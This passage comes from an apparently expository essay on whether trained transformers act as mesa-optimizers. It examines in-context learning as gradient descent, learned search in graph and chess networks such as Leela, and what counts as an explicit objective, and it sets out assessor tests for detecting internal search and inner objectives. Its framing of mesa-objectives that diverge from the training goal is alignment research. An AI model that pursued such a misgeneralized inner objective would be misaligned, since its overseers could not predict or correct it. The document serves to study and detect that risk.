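In the example, the position holding the first pair has access only to that pair, so its estimate after one layer is 0.2, and it passes on an error of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The last position uses this error in its second step, even though its own estimate of 1.0 would give an error of only 1 on the first pair. That step raises its estimate to 1.58, whereas ordinary gradient descent would give 1.5.

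With exact doubling, both methods eventually reach 2. They give different answers when no rule fits perfectly. For the sequence 1, 2, 5, the estimate with the smallest total squared error is 2.4, but stacked causal layers converge to 2.5. The early position fits its own pair exactly and then has no error left, so the last position fits only the last pair. Ding and colleagues proved that, in general, these layers converge to the same answer as online gradient descent, which handles examples one at a time and may not find the best fit even with unlimited examples.

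Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues avoids this by leaving the estimate until the end. For 1, 2, 4, the best-fitting estimate is 10/5. The 10 is the sum of each item times its successor (1 × 2 + 2 × 4), and the 5 is the sum of the squares of every item except the last (1² + 2²). The best prediction is this estimate times the last item, 10/5 × 4, which can be rearranged as 10 × 4/5. The early layers can work on 4/5, and a final attention head like the one above can multiply the result by 10.

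Attention layers can't divide directly, but they can approximate 4/5 by starting with x = 0 and repeatedly replacing x with x + 0.1(4 − 5x). The first three steps give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, approaching 0.8. Multiplied by 10, these become 4, 6 and 7, the same predictions ordinary gradient descent makes after one, two and three steps. To compute 5x, each layer attends to the original earlier items, 1 and 2. These items stay fixed while other positions update their estimates, so those unfinished estimates don't affect the calculation.

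When the items are vectors, the sum of squares becomes a matrix and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. The layers approximate (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹sₜ, where S is the matrix whose columns are the earlier items, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values of Φ. This is a form of preconditioning, or rescaling a problem so that one step size suits every direction. With enough layers, a single gradient step after this rescaling gives the best penalized fit.

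### What the trained networks do

These constructions prove that a transformer could run such algorithms. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues first trained networks made only of linear attention layers on inputs already in the format the propositions require. A single trained layer performed one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Its error matched that of a gradient step with the best learning rate and starting estimate, and its weight matrices visibly had the pattern that Proposition 1 predicts.

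Six-layer linear networks were harder to interpret, but their weights were still highly regular. The researchers replaced the 3,200 parameters of each head in each layer with 16, each scaling a simple block of the weight matrix. The compressed network performed like the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two. This is fairly strong evidence that the 16 numbers capture what the network uses, since the researchers changed the weights themselves and the network still performed as well. But they found the compressed formula convoluted and could not match it exactly to Proposition 2.

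They therefore used one set of probes to read the next item from the activations after each layer, and another to read the preconditioned input, the quantity that plays the role of 0.8 in the example. Both kinds became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts. The probes for the next item are weak evidence, because any network that ends with a good prediction is likely to contain better versions of it in later layers. The probes for the preconditioned input are stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a network that solved the task in some other way would compute that quantity.

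The researchers next trained standard transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and ordinary inputs of one item per position. Most of the findings carried over:

- The first layer learned to copy the previous item into each position, so the network built for itself the paired format that the propositions assume.
- From the second layer on, swapping a softmax attention layer for a linear one trained to imitate it made little difference, provided the items had enough dimensions. The first layer could not be approximated this way.
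- The preconditioned input again became easier to read with depth.
- The errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell with context length in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of Proposition 2's algorithm.

The match in errors is more impressive because the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings to make it perform best, not to make it imitate the networks. Once they gave the algorithm suitable inputs, they also found a similar match when the network could see only part of the system's state and when the rule was nonlinear. For the nonlinear rules, for example, they first applied the sequence generator's nonlinear transformation. But matching error curves can't prove that two algorithms are the same, because different methods of solving the same least-squares problem can be equally accurate.

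As a control, the researchers trained linear networks on sequences that all followed one fixed rule, and found no sign of either proposition's algorithm. One layer easily outperformed a gradient step, the weights were less regular, and the probes for the preconditioned input barely improved with depth. These networks had apparently stored the rule in their weights, so they had nothing to learn from the context. The probes therefore don't give a positive result for every network that predicts such sequences well.

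An assessor could strengthen the case for the standard transformers by shifting a trained network's activations along the directions that a probe uses to read the preconditioned input, then checking whether later layers shrink the change by the predicted amounts. In the worked example, an estimate of 3 corresponds to x = 1.2, and later layers following the algorithm would bring x back to 1.0 and then 0.9. The assessor would need a separate prediction for each layer, because each may have learned its own step size. A network that computed the preconditioned input only as a by-product would carry the change forward or ignore it.

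### Where plain gradient descent fails as a description

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether training must lead to the gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues observed. They studied a single linear attention layer trained on noise-free sequences, each generated by a rule that acts on each coordinate separately and keeps its size fixed. They proved that the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent if the first item in the sequence has a suitably symmetric distribution, such as independent normal coordinates with mean zero, and the weights start from a convenient arrangement.

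A network that runs an optimization step can still predict badly. For normally distributed first items, the average prediction for each coordinate was only a fifth of the true value, however long the context. A coordinate of size 2 needs a learning rate four times smaller than a coordinate of size 1, but the layer has only one rate for all of them. Large coordinates produce the largest squared errors, so training settles on a rate that suits them and is too low for most others. An assessor therefore can't rule out optimization just because a network performs poorly.

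Zheng and colleagues then dropped the symmetry condition, fixed every coordinate of the first item at 1, and proved that the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on the in-context loss. In simulations, the weights strongly showed the expected pattern but also had additional entries, which they interpret as a roughly preconditioned step. They conclude that plain gradient descent generally won't describe such networks without the symmetry condition. This is a serious objection to the simplest form of the hypothesis. It is a less serious objection to the broader claim that the layer improves a fit to its context, because Proposition 2 also relies on preconditioning.

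### Doubts about pretrained language models

All these networks learned from data in which every sequence posed the same kind of problem. Ordinary text is very different, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the results don't transfer to models trained on it. They distinguished the claim that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent from the much stronger claim that pretrained language models do so.

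One of their arguments is that an earlier construction, designed for labeled examples, would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to be zero. The real proportion is far lower. This argument is not decisive, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream can replace those zeros with nonzero values without changing what the construction computes.

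Another argument is that ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled examples in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied substantially, more than they did after fine-tuning with common order-dependent variants of gradient descent. This rules out any algorithm that doesn't depend on order, but causal attention can make an optimizer depend on order too. If the pairs from the sequence 1, 2, 5 arrive in the opposite order, the stacked layers described above settle on 2 instead of 2.5, while the best fit stays at 2.4.

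Shen and colleagues' main experiment compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole of LLaMA-7B or the value weights of one layer, then compared accuracy and the ten most probable tokens. The results were clearly different. With eight examples, fine-tuning classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. In-context learning was generally more accurate and improved faster as examples were added. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples to identify a familiar task, then rely on what it learned about that task in training.

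This is good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model's weights. It is weaker evidence against the process von Oswald and colleagues describe, in which an optimization procedure acts on a small model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues could not test every possible internal model, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. For someone assessing a large language model, the results on small networks provide only a hypothesis to test.

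### Other ways of learning from the context

Work from 2025 and 2026 has complicated the picture. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences that move among ten states, with fixed probabilities for moving from each state to the next. They varied the number of these sets of probabilities in training, then traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed.

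When training included only a few sets of probabilities, the networks memorized them and used the context to identify which set applied. When it included many, they developed an induction head, a circuit that finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. With an intermediate number, some networks first learned the more general induction method and later switched to memorization. Both methods let a network learn from the context without improving an estimate step by step.

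A network that only counts, as an induction head does, can also make the same predictions as one that minimizes an in-context loss. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the state A has been followed by B twice and by C once, so the induction head would predict B with a probability of about two-thirds. The observed frequencies, two-thirds for B and one-third for C, also minimize the log loss on what has followed A so far. An assessor who looks only at the outputs could therefore easily conclude that the network is running an optimization procedure.

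Von Oswald and colleagues considered induction heads as another explanation for their networks' behavior. A typical induction head uses softmax attention to pick out the closest matches, which rapidly becomes less accurate as the items' dimension increases. The later layers of their networks behaved almost linearly, which is much more consistent with least squares than with induction heads. This argument applies to their continuous sequences, but text is made of discrete tokens that often repeat exactly, so looking up earlier matches is far more useful there.

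*When Context Sticks* (2026) summarizes work by Yin and Steinhardt that compared induction heads with heads that carry a "function vector", a compact representation of the task. They found that in larger language models, learning from a few examples depends mainly on the function-vector heads. This fits the suggestion that the examples often help a model select a task it already knows.

An assessor can test whether a network fits its context or selects a rule it already knows by using a rule that lies between familiar ones. Suppose a network was trained only on doubling and tripling sequences, and the assessor gives it 1, 2.5, 6.25. It should predict about 15.6 if it fits its context, and 12.5 or 18.75 if it selects a known rule. This test is hard to design for a large language model because nobody can be sure which tasks were absent from its training data.

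Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the optimization account in *Softmax > Linear*. They found that single-layer softmax transformers trained to classify items from labeled examples behave much like one step of kernel gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that works with similarities between items. The effective learning rate depends on the context and is lower when many examples are close to the item being classified. But the formula they derive also describes a vote in which each example counts in proportion to its similarity to that item. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, so for a single step no experiment can show that one is right and the other wrong.

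Even networks that solve the least-squares problem may not use gradient descent. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites earlier evidence that transformers can carry out methods resembling Newton's, which use curvature as well as slope and usually need fewer steps. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a transformer by hand that approximates the best fit without repeated steps. The weights of its final layer store the required inverse matrix, which is based on the typical spread of the inputs.

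Rescaling the context can reveal whether a network has stored an inverse or computes it from the context. A network that had stored the value 1/5 would correctly predict 8 after 1, 2, 4. After 2, 4, 8, it would predict 64, because the sum of squares is now 20 and the correct inverse is 1/20. A network that computes the inverse from the context would predict 16.

Finally, conclusions based on linear attention may not hold for the softmax attention that language models use. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied examples that are correlated with one another, as neighboring pieces of real text are. When the final item was also correlated with the examples before it, errors fell much more in softmax networks than in linear ones, an advantage that the theory of linear attention does not explain.

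### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Von Oswald and colleagues call the process they found a mesa-optimizer, mainly to emphasize that it arises through training. Hubinger and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring both search and an explicitly represented objective.

There is a good argument that gradient descent qualifies as search. Researchers call it an optimizer when it trains a network, so it would be odd not to call it one when it runs inside a network. Over repeated steps, it also tests a series of candidates, such as 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75, and uses each one's errors to choose the next.

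A single step is much harder to count as search. It starts from a fixed estimate, never checks the result, and computes a weighted sum that could equally be described as a vote. The one-layer networks match their algorithm most closely, but the case that they search is the weakest. The case is stronger for the multilayer networks, because successive layers reduce a remaining error. But in Proposition 2's algorithm, most of those layers approximate a division, and only the last step produces a fitted prediction.

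Von Oswald and colleagues also designed an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves the least-squares problem exactly by inverting a matrix. Networks that combined one ordinary attention layer with one mesa-layer predicted better than the seven-layer transformers. A mesa-layer minimizes the in-context loss more completely than any of the gradient-based layers. But it compares no candidates, like the least-squares calculation that Sourbut raised against Wentworth's definition. How well a network minimizes an objective is therefore a poor guide to how much it searches.

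The requirement of an explicit objective is also difficult to apply. In the example, the loss is 10 at the starting estimate and 2.5 after one step, but the attention head computes neither number. It computes the errors on the two pairs and multiplies them by the earlier items. This gives the network the gradient, but only at the estimates it visits. The gradient at every estimate would determine the loss up to an added constant, which does not affect which estimate is best, but knowing only that the gradient at 0 is −10 is not enough to locate the minimum.

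The networks' weights fix a general procedure for computing errors, which implies a particular loss for any context. In the multilayer networks, this loss is explicit if the word means that an assessor can derive it from the mechanism. The experiments do not establish that it is explicit in the other sense, where some part of the network holds a score that other parts use. It seems fairest to classify the small multilayer networks as mesa-optimizers in a broad sense and borderline cases under the 2019 definition, and to conclude that the one-layer networks do not meet that definition.

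The objective is easier to identify, because von Oswald and colleagues tested their networks on a task for which it was slightly wrong. They gave the trained transformers ordinary regression problems, laid out as an input, its label, the next input, its label, and so on. The networks had never been trained on such problems, but they improved as they saw more examples. However, they also treated each label as if it should predict the next input, which is meaningless. Their errors rose at first, then fell, and a least-squares calculation that included the meaningless pairs produced a similar curve. Adding a specially trained separator token after each label improved the results considerably.

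These networks optimize fit to the context, meaning how well they predict each item from the one before. They continued to do so when it made them worse at the task the researchers had set. This is a small, harmless example of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues worry about, like the maze agent that walks to red furniture. It is a separate question whether an objective that concerns only prediction within the input could amount to a preference about the world.

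## Testing for search over moves or paths

The networks that learn from their context refine one estimate without comparing it with alternatives. A typical mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, would instead compare several plans and pick the best. Chess puzzles and path-finding problems are good tests for this kind of search because they have right answers and an assessor can calculate in advance what a search would have to compute.

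### What an assessor has to find

In the number game 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate problem solving as a repeated cycle of proposing next steps, selecting one and evaluating it. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a player might consider starting with 8 + 8 or 8 ÷ 8. Adding leaves 4, 7 and 16, which can't make 24. Dividing leaves 4, 7 and 1, and (7 − 1) × 4 = 24, so the player divides. This player has generated candidates, worked out their consequences, compared them and selected one.

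Another player might have learned to divide equal numbers whenever two appear. This player also starts with 8 ÷ 8, but never considers adding. With enough rules of this kind, a player could match the searcher on nearly every familiar problem. Right answers therefore can't show that a player is searching, and each of the four steps needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence to look for | What can pass for it |
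|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | Separate representations of two or more options | A fixed list of outputs |
| Working out consequences | Information about what follows an option changes that option's score | A stored verdict on a familiar pattern |
| Comparing | The consequences of different options decide which one leads | Probabilities that have to sum to one |
| Selecting | The leading option determines the output | A leading option that later layers override |

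Search, unlike ordinary prediction, requires working out the consequences of each candidate. Every language model scores all the tokens in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. This resembles search because it involves candidates, comparison and selection, but the scores could come entirely from rules of thumb.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that for networks trained by methods like gradient descent, it isn't obvious what "doing internal search" means. The phrase fits a program in which one routine lists the options and another scores them, but a trained network need not be divided this way. Even for simple devices, it's unclear what counts as search. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, yet one could describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can only approximate a search of unlimited length, perhaps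 using a rule of thumb for each part of the search.

This objection is a good reason to test for the parts of a search, such as scoring an option or eliminating a group of options, rather than for search in general. The parts are easier to define and look for, while a definition that covered every kind of search would be too broad to test. Finding them may still reveal nothing about a goal, since many possible search procedures don't serve a consistent one.

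A search can also consider options other than actions. A maze solver might work backward from the exit, or first look for a point that every route must pass through. It might also rule out a group of routes at once, as binary search discards half the possibilities at each step.

### Networks trained to find paths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on directed graphs, which are points (vertices) joined by one-way edges. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the network must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. Both 3 and 4 come directly after 8, but only 3 leads to 6. The researchers define the lookahead as the number of steps a network must search to find the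 goal, which is two in this example.

The results depended heavily on the training data. Randomly generated graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two. A six-layer network trained on them chose correctly 93% of the time at a lookahead of four, but only 26% of the time at five. The researchers then generated "balanced" graphs, designed so that every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and shortcuts were useless. A network trained on these was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead. Similar training worked, with similar difficulties, when the researchers turned each edge into a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

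To find out how the networks did it, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered vertices and positions in the input to see what information each important attention link depended on. In the method they identified, the position for each vertex stores the set of vertices reachable from it within some number of steps. If the set for vertex 1 contains 3, and the set for vertex 3 contains 5, an attention layer can merge the two sets, adding 5 to the set for vertex 1. The network does this for all vertices in parallel, and a set can double in size at each layer.

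In the network trained on balanced data, the researchers traced this path-merging method on 92% to 99% of the test graphs, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained network, they traced it on at most 5%. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than its training problems required.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As that maximum rose to 50 vertices, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, increasing the number of parameters from 0.9 million to 60.4 million had no clear effect on how much training a network needed. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but acknowledge that much larger models or a different training procedure might. All of these networks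 are tiny by the standards of language models, so I put little weight on them as a forecast of what larger models will learn.

### Why the data can favor a shortcut

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) suggest why the training data matter so much. They trained two-layer transformers to identify which vertices in a 20-vertex graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when a graph consisted of two separate ten-vertex chains, they almost never classified every pair of vertices correctly.

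Lack of depth doesn't explain this failure. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers and nonnegative weights can solve every graph whose connected vertices are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, but not every graph with longer distances. The range triples with each layer because attention multiplies queries, keys and values together. If each covers one step, their product covers three, and the next layer can combine three of these products to cover nine. A ten-vertex chain is nine steps long, so two layers should be enough.

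The cause was that many training graphs had longer paths than the network could follow. On those graphs, training rewarded the shortcut of predicting a connection whenever both vertices had many edges. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs whose paths were too long, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm. Adding harder training problems can therefore make a network less likely to search, if the network doesn't have enough depth to solve them.

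A network may also answer every question about a graph correctly without searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) describes grid graphs in which the difference between two vertices' coordinates determines whether there is a path between them. If edges run only east and north, for example, one vertex can reach another exactly when the second is no farther west or south than the first. A network that has learned the coordinates in training only has to compare them. Its answers would be right at any distance, so the assessor would need a graph without such a layout to test for search.

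### Does merging sets count as search?

Path-merging works out consequences. The vertices directly after the start serve as candidates, and their sets record where each one leads. Path-merging also resembles familiar search algorithms that spread from a starting point, although it starts from every vertex at once.

I think the whole procedure counts as search if the goal determines which set the network uses, even though the network builds the sets in the same way whatever the goal is. The sets are more like a map than a plan, but a person who draws a map and then uses it to choose a road has still compared the roads. The comparison here is very simple, because a set either contains the goal or doesn't, and the network doesn't need to rank the paths.

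The evidence for the last two steps is weaker. Saparov and colleagues counted a graph as explained if they could trace information about every vertex on the correct path through a series of merges to the final position. This does not require showing how the network rejects the other branch. A network they trained on lookaheads of up to 12 was only 53% accurate at a lookahead of 17, but their method still found path-merging in 87% of the graphs at that distance. Finding the merges is therefore not enough to predict the answer, either because the network merged the right sets and failed to use them, or because the method counts too many graphs as explained.

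### The dispute about Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and one sequence position for each of the board's 64 squares. In a single forward pass, it assigns a probability to every legal move.

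The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In a typical puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then replaced the original board's activations with those from the changed board, one square at a time. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of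 0.55.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Deleting the link between these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 links together. The researchers also found heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they blocked the heads that would show where the piece moved on the third move could go next, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

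This is strong evidence that the network uses information about later moves in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues call it look-ahead rather than search because they studied one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose unusual positions. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

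The pseudonymous writer p.b. suggested in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the network might instead have memorized patterns that span several moves, such as a sacrifice that works only if a rook can later reach a certain file. This kind of pattern would also make the rook's destination important, even if the network had no general procedure for working out what happens next.

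To test this, p.b. used 1,895 composed chess problems with one winning move each. These are less like ordinary games and usually require careful calculation. The network chose the right first move in just over half of them, and did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones. Its estimated chance of winning stayed around 40% for the checkmates it solved, however long they were, and was about 30% for those it didn't. According to p.b., this estimate should have been much higher if the network had found a forced win.

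Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard, so the network often found the first move because it looked natural. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. He also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. p.b. granted that the results fit a mixture of patterns and look-ahead, but still thought they ruled out calculation as a substantial source of the network's ability. A test on one unusual kind of problem is too narrow to support that conclusion. The results do show that choosing the first move of a winning line is poor evidence that the network worked out the line.

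### Later studies of Leela

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines and found traces of moves up to the seventh, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The head that links the third move to the first also carries information back from the fifth. It responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they occur at moves one to three or three to five. This suggests a mechanism the network can reuse, not just a separate memory of each combination. But the effects differed greatly between types of puzzle, and Cruz could not tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

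Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. A comparison would produce this effect, but it could also arise because the network's probabilities must sum to one. If two moves both have a score of 2, each gets 50%. Reducing one score to 1 raises the other move to 73% without changing its score. The experiment supports the view that each line's later moves affect its score, but the comparison may happen only when the scores become probabilities. An assessor looking for an earlier comparison should record the scores as well as the probabilities.

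Work on a newer Leela network, BT4, suggests that it evaluates candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computations down into simpler features and identified the 100 that most influenced each of the two leading moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both, and this fell to 1.6% in positions where the network was confident. In those confident positions, removing one feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%. This looks like a network assessing its candidates in parallel and combining the results at the end.

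Lin and colleagues also traced a position in which BT4 gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 29%, less than the 36% it gave a pawn capture. A program that looked even one move ahead would have chosen the checkmate with certainty. Making the network treat the target square as defended by the enemy rook reduced the checkmate's probability to 9%, so information about the defenders affects the move's score. But removing a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability from 29% to 91%.

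Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and found a more systematic version of this failure. After each layer, they read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final choice was a different move. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the link from the third move to the first still mattered, and a probe still found the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

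The later layers seemed to favor safe moves. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, although the solution was usually a check or a capture. When the researchers changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

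An intermediate layer that favored checks and captures would also rank many of these solutions first, without any look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues partly addressed this possibility. They took the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still favored the solution, and deleted the single link from the third move to the first. The solution lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead was decisive in those, while other information was enough to keep the solution ahead in the rest.

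These studies are good evidence that Leela works out some consequences of some moves, and reasonable evidence that it does so for more than one move in parallel. They don't show that it has a general procedure it can apply to any position, and its final choice of move doesn't reliably follow from the look-ahead. I would report "look-ahead in some tactical positions" and leave open whether it is search.

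### What Leela's training rewards

Leela's search program explores possible continuations using the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who will win. It visits promising moves more often and plays the one with the most visits. Jenner and colleagues explain that the network in these experiments was trained on data from searches guided by an earlier network. If a search spent 600 of its 800 visits on one move, the network learned to give that move a probability of 0.75.

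Leela's training was prediction in one respect, since the network had to match fixed targets and its choices didn't affect the positions it saw. But the targets were the results of a search for winning moves, so training rewarded anything that helped the network reproduce those results, including look-ahead. A network trained on ordinary human games has to predict mistakes as well, and most text contains far less of this kind of calculation. Leela shows that matching fixed targets can produce look-ahead, but it is much weaker evidence about how often look-ahead arises when the targets are human moves or words.

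Leela's design also helped, because the model receives the whole board at once and its input includes which squares a piece could reach from each square. Language models have to learn such relationships from text.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that imitating a search differs from playing without one, partly because the games used in training came from a stronger player and led to different positions. To test whether this training explains the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original search on them. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have been rewarded for the solution if these positions had appeared in training. The network's preference for safe moves probably came from ordinary positions, where it usually helps.

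### How far one forward pass can search

The fixed number of layers limits how far a forward pass can search. But the range doubles or triples each time the model merges sets, so a few layers can cover a long path.

However, merging sets requires somewhere to store the intermediate results. In the graph problems, every vertex appears in the input and has a token position that can hold its set. In chess, future board positions don't appear in the input. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are around 27,000 possible sequences of three moves, and Leela has only 64 squares to store information about them. A 15-layer chess network therefore can't examine every continuation by merging sets. It has to ignore most of them, probably using rules of thumb to select which moves to consider.

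A rollout can search for longer because the model can write down where it has been. In a depth-first search, for example, it follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end. From a dead end, it goes back to the last place with an untried branch. Each forward pass only has to read this record and choose the next step. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough to do this efficiently, while a single layer needs an internal representation that grows with the square of the graph's size. Each further layer doubles how far the network can look ahead before it writes the next step.

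Even so, training may not produce such a search. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a written depth-first search, three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. A larger network needed fewer examples but more computation. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network trained on trees one level deep learned most of the procedure, but often failed to back out of a dead end farther down. Training on trees two levels deep taught it to back out, and it could then search deeper trees. This network learned from rewards for success, so it was not a predictor.

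Kim and colleagues tested whether language models could choose which branch of a hidden tree to explore next. A program supplied the branches and noisy estimates of their value. Transformers trained on records of standard search algorithms learned to imitate those algorithms, and could sometimes handle deeper trees than those in their training data. Qwen3-8B, an existing model from 2025, did no better than choosing unexplored branches at random, and did worse when it reasoned at length first. Further training on search records improved it. Because the program did two of the four steps, a good result would show only that the model can select branches.

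As with written arithmetic, a model may reach its answer without using the search it writes out. An assessor can test this by marking the branch that leads to the goal as a dead end in the written search and seeing whether the model turns to another branch. If it does, that is evidence of search in the rollout, but each forward pass may contain only a rule for choosing the next step.

### Separating search from rules of thumb

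The most direct check is to change a distant consequence while leaving everything nearby the same. In the earlier graph, the path from 8 to 6 goes through 3. Replacing 3→6 and 4→1 with 3→1 and 4→6 makes 4 the right choice. Every vertex still has the same number of edges in and out, so a shortcut based on counting edges would give the same answer as before, while a network that searches should switch to 4. The equivalent in chess is to add or move a piece so that a combination fails only on its third or fifth move.

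The assessor can then repeat the test inside the network by replacing only the activations that carry the distant fact. The score of the option that depends on that fact should change, while the scores of unrelated options should stay about the same. The assessor should also check whether the output follows the score, because Leela's output often doesn't.

It is useful to test a network on cases harder than those in training, and cases can be harder in different ways. Cases that need more steps test whether the procedure extends to longer problems. Unfamiliar layouts, like the two chains, test whether the network relies on features that were common in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested unfamiliar layouts with a transformer they had trained to imitate Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. In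 normal chess, the transformer finished above a weakened Stockfish set to level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it still made legal moves more than 99% of the time but finished below level 1. Stockfish calculates from whatever position it is given, so the comparison suggests that the transformer relied more on familiar positions than Stockfish did.

The choice of opponent or measure can hide such a difference. On the website Lichess, the same transformer had almost the same rating in both games, perhaps because human opponents also rely on familiar openings. In another test, Mészáros and colleagues gave White up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king, and the transformer chose Stockfish's favorite move only 2% of the time. But White probably has many winning moves in such positions, so the transformer's other moves may still be good.

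Failure on harder cases doesn't rule out search either. The network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 was still 96% accurate at 14, then fell to 67% at 16. A search with a limited range would fail like this, and so might a store of patterns that covers slightly more than the training data. The assessor can help distinguish the two by holding the number of steps constant and varying how familiar the position is. Accuracy that depends mainly on the number of steps favors a limited search, while accuracy that depends mainly on familiarity favors stored patterns. This test requires knowing what was in the training data, which is why p.b. thought settling the question for Leela might require training new networks on controlled data.

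## Testing for an explicitly represented objective

The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective function as well as search. Researchers have reported goals, plans and values inside several networks, but these words refer to at least three different things, only one of which is an objective function.

### Scoring functions, markers and tendencies

Three heating systems can keep a room near 20 degrees in different ways. The first uses a scoring function. It predicts the temperature that each heater setting would produce, scores each prediction by its distance from 20, and applies the setting with the best score. The second is an ordinary thermostat, which turns on the heater whenever the room is colder than the number on its dial. The dial is a marker for one intended outcome. Turning it to 15 changes where the temperature settles, but the thermostat never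 compares heater settings. The third uses a metal strip that its manufacturer shaped to close a switch when the room falls below 20 degrees. No part of the strip stores the number 20. Its tendency to keep the room near that temperature comes from its shape and materials, much as a network can have a tendency that comes from its weights as a whole.

Only the scoring function meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and only if the system uses it to search. A marker can become part of a scoring function if the system checks candidates against it. In the path-finding transformers that Saparov and colleagues studied, for example, the goal vertex is a marker, and a candidate scores well if the goal can be reached from it. A tendency gives a network a behavioral objective but not a mesa-objective.

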